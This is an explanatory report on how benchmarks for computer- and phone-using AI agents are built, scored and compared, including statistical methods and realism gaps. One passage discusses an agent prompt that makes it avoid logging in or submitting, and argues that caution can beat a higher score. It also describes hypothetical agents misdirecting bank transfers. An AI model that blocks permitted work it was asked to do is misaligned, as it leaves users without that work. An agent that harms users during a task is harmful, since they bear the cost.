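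The fault rate among failures also depends on which failures the auditors choose. *WebChoreArena* (2025) selected the 229 of 684 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed. About 134 of these had a faulty annotation or evaluation, which is 58.5% of the selected tasks but only about 20% of the 684. The rate is higher among the selected tasks because a task that nobody can pass is more likely than an ordinary task to defeat all three agents. The 20% is a minimum, since the reviewers didn't inspect the tasks that at least one agent had passed.

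The share of failures caused by faulty checks will tend to rise as agents improve, because agents complete more of the sound tasks while those with faulty checks remain among the failures. The best verified system on OSWorld had reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). That leaves about as many failed tasks as Epoch AI found with serious errors. The two groups may not match, because lax evaluators let agents pass some faulty tasks and later updates may have repaired others. But at that success rate, a developer can't assume that a failed task reveals a weakness in the agent without looking at the run.

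## When can two agents' scores be compared fairly?

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, settings, tools and test machine. If two agents differ in several of these, a gap between their scores doesn't show which model is better. Even when everything else matches, chance may explain a small gap.

### The same tasks and the same marking

Scores under the same benchmark name can come from different tasks. *PACT* (2026) compares its trained agents with earlier results on OSWorld, but two of the scores it compares come from OSWorld-Verified, whose maintainers have revised many of the tasks and evaluators.

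Xie and colleagues also let testers leave out OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks, and ask them to report whether they did. An agent that completes 300 tasks, none of which use Google Drive, scores 81.3% if all 369 tasks count but 83.1% if only the other 361 do.

Partial credit can make a much larger difference. *PACT* counts only full marks as a success, although OSWorld's evaluators can award partial scores. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3% with partial credit but fully completed only 31.4% of the tasks, according to Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard.

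### Step limits

In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 9.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100, according to Yutori's copy of the official results. OpenCUA-7B, a small open model, led o3 by 15 points at 15 steps but by less than 4 at 100, so the size of its lead depended mostly on the step limit.

Extra steps help some agents more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 42.9% at 15 steps to 62.9% at 100, but OpenAI's computer-use-preview did not improve beyond 50 steps. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported MobileWorld scores of 82.1% with 50 steps and 85.5% with 100.

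Steps can also differ in how much work they contain. Some harnesses let a model send several actions in one response, so an agent can click and type far more often within the same step limit. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, tested GPT-6 Astra with and without this option. It scored 91.6% on OSWorld either way, but the average task took 127 seconds with several actions per response and 183 seconds with one.

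### The software and settings around the model

*Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) compares four phone agents on AndroidWorld using the same model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), device and task instances. The team's own agent, also called Coati, runs as an app on the phone and checks whether each action had the intended effect. It averaged 86.5% over three trials, compared with 77.6% for Artemis and about 59% for FinalRun and Midscene. Coati's developers ran the test and may have configured their own agent best, but the 27-point gap between the highest and lowest scores shows how much the software around a model can matter.

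FinalRun's score also varied between laboratories. In *AndroidFlux*, which used an older Gemini model, it completed 71.6% of the tasks. Nobody has isolated why FinalRun did worse with the newer model, and the two teams may have used different versions or settings.

Agents may also differ in what they can read and control. Some receive only screenshots, while others also get the accessibility tree or can run code. More access doesn't guarantee a higher score. Artemis scored slightly lower (76.5%) when Ying and colleagues let it use adb as well as the accessibility service. But on OSWorld, where code can replace much of the clicking, a comparison should at least state which agents could run code.

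Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting, can affect scores as much as the choice of model. On the 50 OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at low effort and 57.6% at medium. It also took longer at low effort because it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

The best harness may depend on the effort setting. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% when Aggarwal and colleagues connected it directly and 75.6% in OpenAI's Codex harness. At medium effort, the direct connection scored higher, 75.6% to 67.6%. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain part of this reversal, but a result at one effort setting isn't enough to rank the harnesses.

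### Repeated attempts and different machines

Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% on OSWorld-Verified when it made one attempt at each task, and scored 69.9% when it made ten attempts and chose one to submit. The higher score may be useful to someone who can run ten copies of the machine, but it isn't comparable with another agent's single-attempt score.

Testers can also run the whole benchmark several times and report only the best run. Coati scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8% in its three trials, so its best run was about three points above its average. Google reports the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0, according to Steel's leaderboard.

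An agent's score can change between runs, even on matching machines. *AndroidFlux* ran six models on AndroidWorld four times each, with the same Docker image, snapshot, app versions, tasks and seeds. Two models completed the same number of tasks every time, while the other four varied by between 0.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Some screenshots showed half-finished animations, and some apps kept traces of earlier tasks. The servers running the models also added variation. They process requests in groups, and the grouping affects rounding, which can change the action a model chooses even at settings meant to remove randomness.

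XLANG Lab found that slow machines can spoil a task's setup, but fast ones can also cause problems. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 0.03 seconds. GPT-6 Astra then received some screenshots taken before the app had responded. In one case it opened the "Save As" window, but the screenshot didn't show it, and the model requested another almost six seconds later. The model took more steps overall, and its average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

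### Recent scores and their conditions

The table shows some of the highest recent scores on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's figures come from the official verified results as of 7 August 2026, and each is from one run with a limit of 100 steps. Aggarwal and colleagues' figures include partial credit and come from 50 tasks, which they chose so that agents would rank in nearly the same order as on a set of 295.

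| Agent | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Full benchmark, can run code | Yutori |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Full benchmark, no code | Yutori |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Full benchmark, no code | Yutori |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 91.6% | 50 tasks | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 90.8% | 50 tasks, average of five runs | Aggarwal and colleagues |
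| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 87.6% | 50 tasks | Aggarwal and colleagues |

The table lists Claude Opus 5 twice, with scores about four points apart, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5. Comparing agents within one source is safer, but even there the Intelligence Indeed Agent has an advantage over the Claude models because it can run code.

AndroidWorld scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark's public leaderboard accepts results that developers report themselves, including the five perfect scores mentioned earlier. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its own agent and lists Gemini 3.1 at 80.2%. *AndroidFlux* measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.5%, using a prompt written for a different model. HyMobileAgent's lead over Gemini is about 2 points with the first Gemini score and about 17 with the second.

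### How much of the difference could be chance?

Suppose two agents have taken the same test under the same conditions. The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in each score treats every task as an independent trial with the same chance of success. For a success rate p on N tasks, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

A score of 85% on 361 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/361) = 0.037, or plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 81% to 89%. At the same score, the margin would be 6.5 points on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and almost 10 points on a set of 50.

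The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If agent A completes 307 of the 361 tasks and agent B completes 293, A leads by 3.9 points. But if the results were independent, the margin of error on that lead would be 5.5 points, so B might be just as good.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, however, and they probably found many of the same ones easy or hard. Comparing them task by task removes this shared difficulty. Let b be the number of tasks that only A completes and c the number that only B completes. The lead is (b − c)/N, and its margin is

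margin = (1.96/N) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N).

If A completes 20 tasks that B fails, and B completes 6 that A fails, the margin of error falls to 2.7 points and A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts are 60 and 46, A still leads by 14 tasks, but the margin of error is 5.6 points. Pairing the results helps only when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

This method needs each agent's result on every task, which a leaderboard showing only totals doesn't provide. On AndroidWorld, both agents must also be run with the same seed.

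### Tasks that share an app

The formulas above assume that task results are independent, which isn't true of tasks in the same app. An agent that never scrolls through Pro Expense's categories may fail several expense tasks for that one reason, so those failures provide less evidence than the same number of failures in unrelated apps.

The design effect measures how much information the overlap removes. For groups of m results with an average correlation of ρ within each group,

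design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If OSWorld's 361 tasks fell into groups of 36, and results within each group had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be 2.75. The tasks would then give about as much information as 131 independent ones. For an agent scoring 85%, the 95% margin of error would grow from 3.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

*AndroidFlux* measured a similar overlap when it had 18 agents take over from 312 recorded runs, shortly before or after an earlier agent's first mistake, to see how much it would help to go back to before the mistake. Results from the same run had a correlation of 0.09, so the 5,616 comparisons gave only about as much information as 2,200 independent ones.

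### Three successes out of three

The simple margin also fails when there are very few attempts. If an agent completes a task three times out of three, p = 1 and the margin is zero, as if the agent could never fail. But an agent that succeeds half the time still has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the Wilson interval, which remains usable when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For n attempts and z = 1.96, it has

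centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

With three successes in three attempts, the Wilson interval runs from about 44% to 100%. With 361 tasks and a success rate of 85%, it runs from about 81% to 88%, almost the same as the simple interval.

D'Oro and colleagues tested the simple and Wilson intervals in simulations based on DigiWorld results, where most configurations had either no successes or no failures. With three attempts, the simple interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

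### The hierarchical bootstrap

A Wilson interval works for one configuration, but in DigiWorld attempts are nested within configurations, configurations within templates, and templates within apps. D'Oro and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the existing results and measuring how much the score changes.

To begin, they average the results within each app and then average the 15 app scores. This gives each app equal weight, although the online shop has 58 templates and the music app only 14. They then calculate the interval as follows:

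1. Within each app, draw as many templates as it originally had. Put each template back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each template drawn, resample its configurations, treating the four kinds of variation separately.
3. For each configuration drawn, resample the agent's attempts in the same way.
4. Average the results within each app again, then across the apps, to get a new overall score.
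5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the new scores form the interval.

D'Oro and colleagues checked the method in 200 simulated experiments with known true scores. Intervals computed by resampling only the attempts contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the templates too raised it to 95%, the correct rate for a 95% interval.

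Templates matter so much because some tasks are far harder than others. D'Oro and colleagues set the spread in success rates to about 25 percentage points between templates in the same app and 5 points between configurations of the same template. A tester who resamples only the attempts ignores the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

The size of the improvement depends on these assumptions. In another simulation with less variation between templates, the intervals from resampling only the attempts contained the true score 60% of the time. The full method's intervals contained it every time, so they were wider than necessary.

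On DigiWorld, the score intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, and D'Oro and colleagues conclude that the difference isn't statistically meaningful. Overlap alone doesn't establish this. Both models attempted the same templates, so an interval for the difference between their paired results could still exclude zero.

### Why pass@k misleads

Pass@k is the score that a blind replay script can expect on a fixed benchmark, and it also ignores the harm that failed attempts can do to the agent's user. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of transferring $200 to the right person. Its pass@3 score is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, because the benchmark restores the phone after each attempt and needs only one success. A user whose first transfer goes to a stranger doesn't get the money back by trying again. The user's chance of a correct transfer without an earlier mistake is still 60%.

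The score also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A benchmark has an evaluator for this, but an ordinary user may have to check every result. Agent S3's ten-attempt score avoids this problem because the agent chooses an attempt without seeing the evaluator's scores. The method still needs ten separate copies of the machine, though, and a user can't copy a bank account or the people who receive messages.

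### From the benchmark to other work

Better statistics can't make a benchmark representative. The hierarchical bootstrap keeps DigiWorld's 15 apps fixed, so its interval applies only to those apps. Thousands more attempts would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how agents perform on other apps. OSWorld's simple margin treats its tasks as a random sample from a larger collection, but the students who built the benchmark chose tasks they could set up and check automatically, rather than drawing them at random from the work people do.

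MiniMax M3, an open model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, with a simple interval of roughly 71% to 80%. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it completed only 28.9% of a different set of desktop tasks. The new tasks are longer and scored differently, so the drop doesn't mean the original score was wrong. But readers couldn't have predicted the drop from the original interval.

### What a single success rate hides

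OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. Some tasks use less common apps, some need at least four apps, and others run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record of the run instead of inspecting only the final files, and decides which subgoals each step worked on and completed. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

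| Model | Tasks completed | Subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 |

The top three models complete almost the same share of tasks, and with 305 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance. But assuming tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Claude Opus 5 missed more than half. A person taking over an unfinished task would therefore usually have less left to do after GPT-5.6 Sol than after Claude Opus 5.

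MiniMax M3 completed only 29% of tasks but more than half of the subgoals, so it made progress on some of the tasks it failed. The step records suggest that its clicking could be improved. Its clicks advanced the current subgoal only 39% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5, and it often missed the button it was aiming for. Its keyboard actions advanced the subgoal 78% of the time.

An agent can complete every subgoal and still waste many steps, as Claude Opus 5 did in one task when it spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Claude Opus 5 also abandoned impossible subgoals sooner than Claude Sonnet 5, spending an average of 9.5 steps on each one it attempted, compared with 39.8 for Sonnet 5.

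These details depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues compared its decisions with human annotations. It correctly identified whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It was much less reliable at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible or whether a particular step made progress, so the figures for clicks and keystrokes are less certain than those for completed subgoals. The judge also assessed its own model's runs and ranked four Claude models above itself, which makes strong favouritism unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

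## What does control leave out of real phone and computer use?

AndroidWorld and OSWorld leave out many conditions of ordinary use, usually because of a particular design choice. Some of these choices are necessary for control, while others only save work. Researchers have restored several of the missing conditions, mostly one at a time and without changing the tasks, to find out how much each matters.

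### Apps that need an account

AndroidWorld leaves out most banking, shopping, travel and social apps because it has to reset and read every app's records, and these apps need a login and keep their records on company servers. Even its three Chrome tasks use a page stored on the phone.

For *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 volunteers for examples of what they do on their phones, such as messaging a friend or buying something online. The resulting benchmark covers 17 services, including WhatsApp, Amazon, Instagram and Uber Eats, none of which is among AndroidWorld's 20 apps. It uses replicas because the live apps are hard to control. For example, an app may offer different search suggestions on two devices, or its shopping cart may be available in one run but not another.

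Most evaluations also drop OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks because of technical problems with the accounts, according to Epoch AI.

Fixed app versions also leave out the variation in real apps. Updates move buttons and add features, and companies often show different designs to different users to see which works better. The nearest evidence on how much this matters is Tran and colleagues' finding that agents performed worse when they did the same tasks in different apps. An update usually changes less than a switch to a rival app, so its effect is probably smaller.

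### Are open-source programs a fair substitute?

Rawles and colleagues accept that testing popular apps would be good, but argue that open-source apps are often harder to use because they are less polished and have fewer shortcuts. In their example, an agent that had to delete all the notes in an app kept looking for a "delete all" button that didn't exist, instead of deleting the notes one by one.

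If open-source apps are harder, AndroidWorld scores may underestimate how well agents would do on popular apps. But one failed run doesn't show that open-source apps are harder in general, and a harder app isn't necessarily more realistic. A popular shopping app may have clearer menus but also adverts, sponsored results and requests to log in again. Suppose an agent could complete 95% of tasks in such an app without these obstacles, but they cause a quarter of its runs to fail. Its success rate would be about 71% (0.95 × 0.75), lower than the 80% it might score in a clumsier app with no adverts.

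Epoch AI thinks OSWorld's use of Linux and mostly open-source programs is probably a minor problem. Developers may focus on the systems most people use, and OSWorld scores would then lag behind agents' abilities on Windows. But Epoch AI expects major developers to train on data from every available system, and it cites an experiment in which adding training data from a second operating system improved performance on the first. In the same experiment, agents trained on only one system did worse on the other than agents trained directly on it, so the skills transferred only partly.

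This argument is fairly convincing for menus and dialog boxes, since sorting a column in LibreOffice is much like sorting one in Excel. It doesn't apply to conditions that the tests leave out on every operating system, such as a company login or a colleague editing the same document.

### Short histories and tidy screens

AndroidWorld's checks depend on an emptied message database and a limited number of invented records. A phone in daily use may hold years of messages and several contacts with the same name.

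This clutter makes the right record harder to find, but it can also help. An assistant told to text Jane could use earlier conversations to work out which Jane the user means. Xie and colleagues say that practical assistants will need to adapt to their users and remember past interactions. OSWorld doesn't test this, because each task starts from a restored machine.

An untidy screen makes tasks harder too. The agent's success rate fell sharply when Xie and colleagues moved, shrank or covered the windows in OSWorld. The agent sometimes found the right window but didn't maximise it, then got stuck on something else.

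The experiment probably exaggerates the effect a little, because Xie and colleagues chose tasks on which agents had done relatively well. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the score might have fallen on a second run even without the disturbance.

*WorldGUI* (2025) describes desktop tests that change the starting point but keep the same goal. A script may complete some steps in advance, or open random tabs and settings. If the script has already opened a drop-down menu, an agent that follows its usual plan and clicks the menu will close it.

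People also change their display settings and keep them for years. *AndroidReality* made the display more compact in some AndroidWorld tasks, and the average success rate of six models fell from 59% to 12.5%. When changes to the display moved a button, agents often tapped where it used to be, then tapped there again. The result is uncertain because each model seems to have attempted only about eight of these tasks, once each. The missed taps could also have come from a harness that converted screen positions incorrectly after the change.

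### Interruptions

An emulator with no live services or other people leaves out common interruptions of real phone use, such as incoming messages, adverts that cover the screen and dropped connections, unless the tester adds them. OSWorld is less isolated because some of its tasks use live websites, where Xie and colleagues saw agents leave pop-ups open and get distracted by adverts.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, added disturbances to AndroidWorld. They wrote 120 new tasks for its apps, bringing the total to 236, and disturbed each run once, at a random point. In some runs, a permission request, notification or full-screen advert appeared. In others, the screen stopped responding for one or more steps, or the phone jumped to the home screen or the list of recent apps. To choose realistic disturbances, they first watched three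 agents attempt 600 everyday tasks on physical phones.

The table gives some of the success rates, in percent.

| | No disturbance | Pop-up | Frozen screen | Jump to another screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 26.3 |

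All 16 models in the experiment did worse with pop-ups, while people did just as well as they did without them. Newer models may handle pop-ups better, but the comparison shows that an interruption people barely notice can stop an agent from finishing a task.

The size of the loss is less certain. The scores are pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. If a pop-up cut an agent's chance of success on one attempt from 90% to 60%, its pass@3 score would fall only from 99.9% to 93.6%. On harder tasks, pass@3 can instead make a drop look larger. The frozen screen can also use up a quarter of the original step limit, but Gan and colleagues raised the limit by only 15%, so some agents may have run out of steps after a long freeze.

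These scores also don't predict an agent's average performance in daily use, because every disturbed run contained an interruption. If a share q of real tasks includes one, then

expected success = (1 − q) × undisturbed score + q × disturbed score.

If pop-ups appeared in a fifth of its tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would average 0.8 × 74.2 + 0.2 × 64.8 = 72.3%. The average would fall by only about two points, even though the score on interrupted tasks is 9.4 points lower.

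The slower an agent works, the more likely it is to be interrupted during a task. Rawles and colleagues report that their agent took 3.9 minutes per task on average, and that agents took about three times as long as people. If messages arrived at random, on average once every ten minutes, the chance of at least one arriving during a task would be 1 − e^(−0.39) = 32% for the agent and 12% for a person who took 1.3 minutes.

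### How agents lose the thread

*AndroidReality* reports larger losses than Gan and colleagues found for the leading models. Six GUI-Owl models scored 13 to 25 points lower with its disturbances, which include display changes and delays as well as pop-ups. It also reports a loss of about 36 points for a UI-TARS model, but that model's undisturbed score comes from another paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

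The agents could take 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so the extra tap to close a pop-up doesn't explain the losses. In one task, GUI-Owl-32B had to record and save an audio clip. When a security warning appeared, the agent opened the security settings and never returned to the recorder. Other agents dismissed the interruption correctly but then resumed at the wrong step, or stopped as if they had finished.

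To try to prevent these failures, the researchers had GUI-Owl-7B check before each action whether it was stuck, distracted or off course. The number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The check made the agent better in general, but the disturbances still caused about 15 extra failures, compared with 16 before.

These experiments use AndroidWorld's apps, but the problem also occurs in other apps. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added permission dialogs, battery warnings and update prompts to commonly used Android apps and found that leading agents did substantially worse.

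Agents trained in an environment without interruptions may not learn to handle them. Gan and colleagues gave GUI-Owl-7B further training on undisturbed tasks. Its score without disturbances rose from 63.1% to 69.9%, but its score with pop-ups rose only from 43.2% to 45.3%, so the gap widened. Training with pop-ups raised the pop-up score to 54.2%. Training on sudden jumps to another screen helped much less, raising success on tasks with those jumps only from 26.3% to 29.2%.

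The disturbances are simpler than many real interruptions. Both AndroidWorld-based tests keep the original goal and evaluator, so an agent never has to change its plan because of a notification's content. The recovery procedure in *AndroidReality* forbids the agent to engage with that content. On a real phone, a message cancelling dinner might arrive while the agent is booking the table. An agent that always dismissed notifications could do well in these tests but miss the cancellation and book the table anyway.

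### Tasks that a program can score

Automatic scoring also limits which tasks a benchmark includes. A program can check whether a message contains certain words, but it can't easily judge whether a reply to an upset friend is tactful. This is one reason AndroidWorld's texting task specifies the exact message. A real user might also answer a question from the agent about the wording halfway through the task.

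OSWorld has more varied requests, but most are short. According to an analysis cited by Epoch AI, most tasks can be done with fewer than ten clicks, text entries and keyboard commands, while about 12% need more than 20 and 5% need more than 50. Epoch AI describes the tasks as realistic but typically only part of a larger activity, such as adding page numbers to a document. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent could write, illustrate and format the whole document.

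Xie and colleagues relied on popular forum posts and tutorials, which may also skew their selection of tasks. People usually look for help with things they don't know how to do, so this method may miss the routine chores they would most like to hand over.

### Mistakes that a reset erases

Resetting the test environment makes testing safe, but it also removes the lasting consequences of mistakes. Rawles and colleagues adapted a web agent called SeeAct, whose prompt told it not to log in, create accounts or make a final submission, and to stop if a task required potentially harmful actions. This caution could prevent a serious mistake on someone's own phone, but on an emulator that AndroidWorld will soon reset, it can lower the agent's score without protecting anyone.

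For example, one agent might make 90 of 100 bank transfers correctly and send the other ten to the wrong people. A more cautious agent might make 80 correctly and send nothing for the other 20. A benchmark that counts only correct transfers would score the first agent ten points higher. But if a misdirected transfer costs the user more than a correct one is worth, the second agent is the better choice.

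Xie and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in their 2024 experiments, which they attribute to the agents' limited abilities. They also note that there was no reliable way to measure the safety of an agent developed in isolation. More capable agents could do more damage, and a success rate alone wouldn't show that damage.

### Which omissions does control require?

Control requires a restorable starting state, reproducible responses and a consistent verdict. A phone without disturbances makes all three easier to achieve, but none requires it. Gan and colleagues used one fixed seed for the task details and another for the disturbances, so other testers can reproduce both. The table separates the omissions that control requires from those that mainly save work.

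| Missing condition | Can testers restore it and keep control? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Live commercial services | No, only imitate them with replica apps | Companies control the records and can change the app |
| Updates and redesigns | Yes, by testing several fixed versions | Each version may need new setup code and checks |
| Years of personal data | Yes, with invented records | Realistic histories take work, and real ones are private |
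| Pop-ups and delays | Yes, with a fixed seed | Someone has to design them and check that the task is still possible |
| Replies from real people | No, only imitate them with scripts or simulated users | People don't respond the same way every time |
| Long or open-ended tasks | Partly, with human or AI judges | Judges cost more and are less consistent |
| Irreversible harm | No, but evaluators can record the mistake | A reset has to undo the agent's actions |

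A benchmark can often measure part of what control leaves out. No test should send a stranger real money, but an evaluator can check the recipient's name before the environment is reset and score a transfer to the wrong person as worse than an unfinished one. AndroidWorld and OSWorld give both outcomes a zero to keep scoring simple, although control doesn't require it.

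## How much realism can be rebuilt inside a controlled environment?

No tester can reset Gmail or read a bank's records, so a controlled test that includes such services needs copies of them. Developers make these copies in several ways, from installing real server software on their own machines to having an AI model write a look-alike app. Some developers also imitate the people an agent deals with, using emails that arrive during a task and simulated users who answer its questions.

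### Installing real server software

Some online services run on software that anyone can install, such as GitLab, where programmers store and share code, and Moodle, which universities use to run courses. A benchmark that includes an installed copy of GitLab has the same pages, menus and error messages that a company using GitLab would see, so there is little need to test how faithful the copy is. Testers can reset the service by restoring its database, and an evaluator can read the result from that database.

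*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for phone tasks, some of which also require the agent to consult a user. Testers then have to keep the servers running themselves, which is one reason D'Oro and colleagues could test only part of MobileWorld.

A private copy of GitLab also starts empty, so it contains only the projects and colleagues that the benchmark's developers invent. The method can't reproduce Gmail, Amazon or a bank's website, because the companies that run them don't release their server software.

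### Building replica websites by hand

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 31 self-hosted websites. GitLab and Moodle are the real software, but most of the others are replicas, such as MailHub (Gmail), TeamChat (Slack), VaultBank (Chase's online banking) and ExpenseFlow (Oracle's expense system). The new names avoid trademark problems and make an agent less likely to close a tab and then open the real Gmail by mistake.

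Each replica stores its contents, such as the emails in an inbox or the payments in an account, as structured text that a program can read and write. Before a task, the setup code loads the initial contents. The agent then uses the website through the browser, as a person would, and the evaluator reads the final contents and any files the agent uploaded. A browser cookie keeps each agent's data separate, so several agents can use one website at once. DigiWorld's purpose-built phone apps give testers similar control over stored data.

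This design avoids many of the website faults that XLANG Lab had to repair in the original OSWorld. Some outside variation remains because agents can still search and browse the open web. Yuan and colleagues focused their validation on the AI models that help score and run the tasks, rather than on how closely each website behaves like its original.

### Generating apps with coding agents

Building replicas by hand takes a lot of programming. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleWoB*, give most of this work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. ScaleWoB, whose name refers to World of Bits, generates each app in three stages:

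1. A coding agent receives a description of a real app and, if available, screenshots. It writes a design document, builds the app, reviews the result and revises it over several rounds.
2. A coding agent adds more invented data and a set of related tasks, changes the app where a task requires it, and writes a checking program for each task.
3. Another agent attempts the tasks. Human experts examine its failures, and if the app or task is at fault, they send it back for repair.

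The result is a web page that needs no server and stores its data in the browser. One command resets the page, and another runs the check. These pages need far less computing power than emulators, and a tester can typically run 8 to 16 or more at once. But agents get only screenshots, not an accessibility tree, and each task stays within one app.

Building the app before most of its tasks reduces the risk that it will work only along one planned route. Liu and colleagues also argue that full access to the app's data allows perfectly precise checks, but that access doesn't guarantee that a check tests for the right result. If a coding agent misunderstands which emails the user wants to archive, it may build the same mistake into both the task and the check. The third stage could miss this, because the experts examine failures, and a lax check produces a success. Random inspections may catch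 some of these errors. People verified every task and app in the published benchmark of 120 tasks, but ScaleWoB has generated more than 1,000 tasks in total.

The 120 tasks cover 63 simulated phone apps and come from requests by 86 people. Five agents completed 27.9% of the tasks on average, while people completed 92.1%, so broken tasks can't explain most of the agents' failures. Copying the controls of commercial apps also showed that agents have trouble operating some of them. Eleven tasks required actions such as dragging a slider to an exact position or setting a date with a scrolling picker. People completed all 11, Gemini 3 Pro completed five, and each of the other agents completed fewer than two on average.

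To test fidelity, Liu and colleagues gave the same five agents 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps and had people judge the results. The agents ranked in the same order as in the simulations, though their success rates could still have differed.

*OpenComputer* (2026) generates tasks and checks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and creative software, instead of generating the applications themselves. This keeps the software authentic but restricts the benchmark to applications whose state a program can inspect. Across its 1,000 tasks, leading agents often made progress but had trouble finishing when success depended on details such as saved files, metadata or hidden side effects.

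### Simulating commercial phone apps

AppSim-Bench combines coding agents with closer human direction. For each of its 17 apps, Feng and colleagues specified the data, the pages and how the pages connect, and supplied screenshots of the original app. Coding agents wrote the app, and people then tested and corrected it. The apps run on Android rather than in a browser.

The developers copied only what the 557 tasks need. In the simulated WeChat, for instance, a user has a name, a picture and a status, but no record of when they last logged in. The construction log for Uber Eats records 23 rounds of human review for ten pages. Reviewers had to fix faults such as wrong quantities in the shopping cart and shops that didn't respond to a tap. The whole app still took only 2 hours and 22 minutes to build.

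Before each run, the tester clears the app's data and restores the initial state for that task. The app records relevant events, such as sent messages and orders, and the evaluator compares those records with the goal. For tasks that require an answer, software extracts it from the agent's reply and compares it with the correct one. People checked 3,933 of these extractions and found no errors.

Feng and colleagues tested how realistic the apps look by showing seven people matching images from the real and simulated versions and asking which was real. For single screenshots, they were undecided in 46% of 510 judgements. When they chose, they mistook the simulation for the real app 19% of the time. For sequences of screenshots, they were undecided less often (36%) and wrong less often when they chose (15%).

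Feng and colleagues describe this as evidence of high visual fidelity. The copies are clearly good, but someone who couldn't tell them from the real apps would be wrong in half of the decided cases. Participants picked out the real app in about 44% of judgements on single screenshots and 55% of those on sequences, counting undecided answers as misses. Watching an app in use apparently reveals differences that aren't visible in a still image. Neither test shows whether an agent would act the same way in both versions.

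A second test concerned the pages that the developers left out. An agent that opens one sees a notice that the page is under development, so it can tell that it has taken a wrong turn. In a real app it would find a working page and might get lost there. In 654 runs by three agents in six of the apps, only 28 (4.3%) reached such a notice and still succeeded, so the notices can't have raised the scores much. The test can't show how many successful runs would have failed with the adverts, personal recommendations and slow connections that the simulation also leaves out.

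The best of 19 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the tasks, and 28.6% of the tasks were not completed by any agent. In one of these unsolved tasks, the agent has to find the total price of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon shopping cart. The correct answer is 3,118.98, and every total the agents reported was too low, probably because they stopped scrolling before the end of the list.

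### Workflows that take hours

Replica services also make longer tasks possible, because an agent can move between email, banking and office software with records of the same events. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 of these workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, based on time ranges from two annotators per task, compared with about two minutes for the median task in the original OSWorld.

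Yuan and colleagues start each task from the records of one consistent user profile. If the user flew to a conference, the ticket in the inbox, the bank charge and the calendar dates all match. The researchers collected or adapted real documents where possible, and invented records only for reasons such as privacy or control.

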